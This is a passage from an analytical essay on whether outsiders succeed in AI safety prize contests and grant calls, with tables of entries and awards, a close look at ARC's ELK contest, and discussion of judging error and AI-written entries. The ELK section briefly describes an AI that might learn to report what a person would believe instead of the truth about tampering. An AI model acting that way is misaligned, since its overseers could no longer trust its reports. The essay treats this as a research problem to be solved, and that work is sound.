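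In an earlier program, the UK AI Security Institute looked for ways to protect the systems society depends on, such as financial markets and healthcare, from risks AI might introduce. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports more than 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000.

Prize contests are more like InnoCentive, because entrants submit finished work. The oldest one covered here ran for four rounds, for which *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and awards to 6, 5, 2 and 4 people. The success rate was around 15% in each of the first three rounds and 40% in the last. The last round had the fewest entries and the most prize money, which probably explains the jump better than a sudden improvement in entrants.

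The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. In one winning entry, the model had to complete a famous saying with a different ending, and larger models were more likely to give the usual one. The organizers offered ten third prizes, five second prizes and a grand prize, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*, their announcement after the first round. They awarded 11 third prizes and no second or grand prizes.

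The Inverse Scaling Prize has two published denominators. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* gives "over 80 unique submissions", while the later paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), gives 99. The larger number may include tasks that people revised and resubmitted. The success rate is 11% with 99 submissions and nearly 14% with 80.

The remaining contest, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), took place in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a research organization with a staff of two, offered prizes for ways to train an AI system to answer honestly. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes.

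In the table, "missing" means that the organizers' announcements do not give the figure.

| Call | What an award meant | Entries | Awards | Awards per entry | Number of entrants | Entrants' fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Judges liked a piece of work on alignment | 99 | 17 | 17% | missing | missing |
| ELK contest, 2022 | A proposal survived all the known objections | 197 | 32 | 16% | 25 in the first round, then missing | missing |
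| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Larger models did worse on a task | 99, or over 80 | 11 | 11–14% | missing | missing |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | The institute funded a research plan | over 300 | 20 | under 7% | missing | missing |
| Alignment Project, first round | The institute funded a research plan | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% | missing | missing, except for some grantees |

The last column, the one that matters for outsiders, is almost empty. The table also leaves out the number of people who could have entered, because nobody knows how many read each call and decided against it. None of the organizers gave the same task to a chosen group of insiders. These figures therefore cannot show whether outsiders did better or worse than insiders in any of the five calls.

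### Working through the ELK contest

ELK is the best case to examine closely because ARC published the rules, its reasons for rejecting ideas and some figures on the entrants.

In the problem, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief, or the AI itself, might tamper with the camera so that the diamond seems to be there when it isn't. The AI may be able to predict the tampering, and its owners want it to report this. But if they train it by rewarding answers that look right to people, it may learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would produce honest answers even when people can't check them.

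For each method it had thought of, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could describe a situation in which the method would fail, which it called a counterexample. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win $5,000 for a method that handled every counterexample published so far, even if ARC could then think of a new one. They could win $50,000 for an idea that was new to ARC and either sufficiently promising or sufficiently hard to find a counterexample to.

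The success rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a contribution. The shares in this table are derived from ARC's totals.

| What counts | Number | Share of 197 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 0 | 0% |
| Winning the $50,000 prize | 0 | 0% |
| Winning any prize | 32 | 16% |
| Winning a prize or an honorable mention | 56 | 28% |
| Giving ARC an idea it had not considered | "several" | unknown |

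The largest prize ARC paid was $20,000, and ARC described counterexamples to all the main prizewinning strategies. So none of the 32 entrants "solved" an AI safety problem.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay encouraging people to enter, describes the contest's main purpose as finding people ARC might hire. ARC also wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The right measure for those aims would be how many entrants went on to do useful research. The prize totals don't show that, so they don't mean the contest failed.

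The next step is to count people, because one person could submit several proposals but would not get a separate prize for each. ARC reported the number of people only for the first round. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and gave awards to eight. But the list of winners has only seven different names, because Jacob Hilton appears twice, once alone and once with a partner. The first-round success rate was therefore 28% per person, or 32% if Hilton counts twice.

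If entrants averaged 1.2 proposals each throughout the contest, as they did in the first round, the 197 proposals came from about 164 people. Dividing the 32 prizes by 164 gives a rate of about 20%. This estimate is rough because some prizes went to teams and later entrants may have behaved differently. Later entries also had to address any counterexamples ARC had added, and ARC says its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest.

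Comparing the success rates of outsiders and insiders requires knowing who the losing entrants were. ARC named many of the successful entrants, so a reader could look up their careers and might find that, say, 16 of the 32 prizes went to outsiders (an invented figure). If outsiders had sent in 49 of the 197 proposals, their success rate would be 33%, compared with 11% for insiders. If they had sent in 148, the two rates would be reversed.

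ARC could fill this gap. It should know who most of the entrants were, because they had to share a document with it. A researcher could classify each entrant as an insider or outsider from their public record at the end of 2021, without seeing who had won. The result would still be imprecise. If half the proposals came from outsiders, one group would have to win about twice as often as the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

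It would also be hard to define an outsider. Holden Karnofsky, who says he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, would have won $15,000 in the first round, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. He was an outsider by education, with almost no formal technical training. But he had discussed AI safety at length with ARC's head, and few people could have been better placed to find out what ARC was looking for.

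The closest thing to an insider comparison is ARC's own earlier work. ARC says that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. A few families of ideas covered about 90% of the proposals. The argument that a large crowd can succeed even if each member has little chance depends on people trying different things, but many of these entrants tried the same thing. ARC's researchers had also worked on the problem for longer than the entrants, so the comparison with ARC's earlier work is unequal. A fair test would give experienced alignment researchers the same problem, the same few weeks and the same prizes, and hide everyone's names from the judges.

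The essay reports that ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. If they were, the outsiders who did enter were probably more confident than most, and their results would not show how those who stayed out would have done.

### Errors in judging

InnoCentive's seekers could often test a solution by measuring a chemical's yield or purity, but judges in AI safety often have to decide whether an idea would work on systems that don't exist yet. ARC says it had to make "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that it no doubt made plenty of mistakes.

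Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much researchers agree about such ideas. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. From these scores they selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had clearly preferred one to the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time.

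A contest judge would probably do worse than this on close decisions, because judges can't skip the entries they feel unsure about. Baig and colleagues kept only cases where the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Before the discussion, and without any filter for confidence, researchers comparing proposals on the same question agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussion they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose to 68% only among strongly confident judgments.

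Researchers can also agree and be wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers will then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77% implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. Researchers who share mistaken beliefs could agree this often and be right less often.

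Judging may be better in a real contest. All 135 proposals came from one AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, and had already been through several rounds of selection, so they may have been unusually close in quality. The researchers also had little time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the published schedule supports this. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which more time should help prevent. But more reading time wouldn't settle another 23%, which came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations.

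Random errors in judging tend to hide differences between outsiders and insiders. Suppose each group submits 100 entries, and 5 of the outsiders' and 15 of the insiders' deserve a prize. Suppose also that the judges assess 90% of entries correctly.

| | Outsiders | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100 | 100 |
| Deserve a prize | 5 | 15 |
| Deserve one and get it | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Don't deserve one but get it | 9.5 | 8.5 |
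| Win rate | 14% | 22% |

Insiders are three times as likely to send in a deserving entry, but their win rate is only about 1.6 times as high. Although the judges are right nine times out of ten, half of the prizes go to undeserving entries because these far outnumber the deserving ones. A finding that outsiders did nearly as well as insiders could therefore mean that the judges couldn't tell good entries from bad ones.

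Judges may also make different mistakes about the two groups. An outsider's proposal is more likely to rest on assumptions that the judge doesn't share, which would count against it. But a judge who doesn't know the outsider's field may mistake a standard method for a new one. In the *TASTE* discussions, about 9% of disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work.

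An organizer can reduce these problems by having at least two people judge each entry separately, without seeing the entrants' names, and by publishing how often the judges agreed. Where possible, someone should check the winners again later. Hindsight neglect, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, showed larger models doing worse, but OpenAI's GPT-4 reversed the trend the following year. The entry met the contest's criteria and may still have been useful, but a count of lasting findings might leave it out.

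### Entrants who use AI

InnoCentive's figures date from when entering a contest usually took days of a person's own work (43 hours on average in the survey). An entrant can now use an AI model to write a proposal in minutes, so the old entry rates are a poor guide to contests today.

The effort of entering used to filter out many weak ideas. On average, 241 people opened each InnoCentive problem and ten submitted something. If half of those who opened a problem had a model write an entry, the seeker would get about 120 entries. At ten minutes each, judging them would take 20 hours instead of less than two. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* similarly warns that AI-assisted and AI-generated papers could overwhelm reviewers at scientific journals.

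Judges will also find it harder to spot weak entries from their writing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so a model's unusual ideas were not usually good ones that researchers had overlooked. AI judges aren't yet a solution either. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preferences on 60% of pairs.

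If many outsiders enter with weak AI-written proposals, their win rate will fall. But AI could also help outsiders more than insiders, by supplying knowledge of the field that outsiders lack. A physicist with a good idea about AI safety no longer needs to spend weeks finding out what others have tried. None of the five calls in the table reports how entrants used AI, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

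Organizers could ask every entrant which models they used and for what. They could also give the problem to a current model on its own, with a fixed budget, and have the judges assess its answers alongside the entrants'. If the model's answers win as often as those from outsiders who used it, the outsiders' success may owe little to their different backgrounds.

### A citation rewritten

Here is an invented but typical overclaim:

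> A study of 12,000 scientists found that outsiders are better than experts at solving hard problems. The same is true in AI safety, where newcomers solved dozens of problems in the ELK contest and the UK government has since backed 60 more.

Only 320 of the 12,000 rated their distance from the problem, and all 320 had chosen to submit something, so the study did not compare outsiders in general with experts. ELK was a single problem that nobody solved, and ARC didn't say how many of the entrants were newcomers. The 60 grants went to both insiders and outsiders for work they had not yet done.

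A defensible version is longer and less exciting:

In a survey of 320 people who had submitted solutions on InnoCentive between 2001 and 2005, those who rated a problem as further from their own field were somewhat more likely to have won. The result was borderline significant, and a later survey on the same site found no overall trend. In AI safety, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its 2022 ELK contest and awarded 32 prizes, none for a full solution. It did not publish the entrants' backgrounds, so the win rate for outsiders is unknown.
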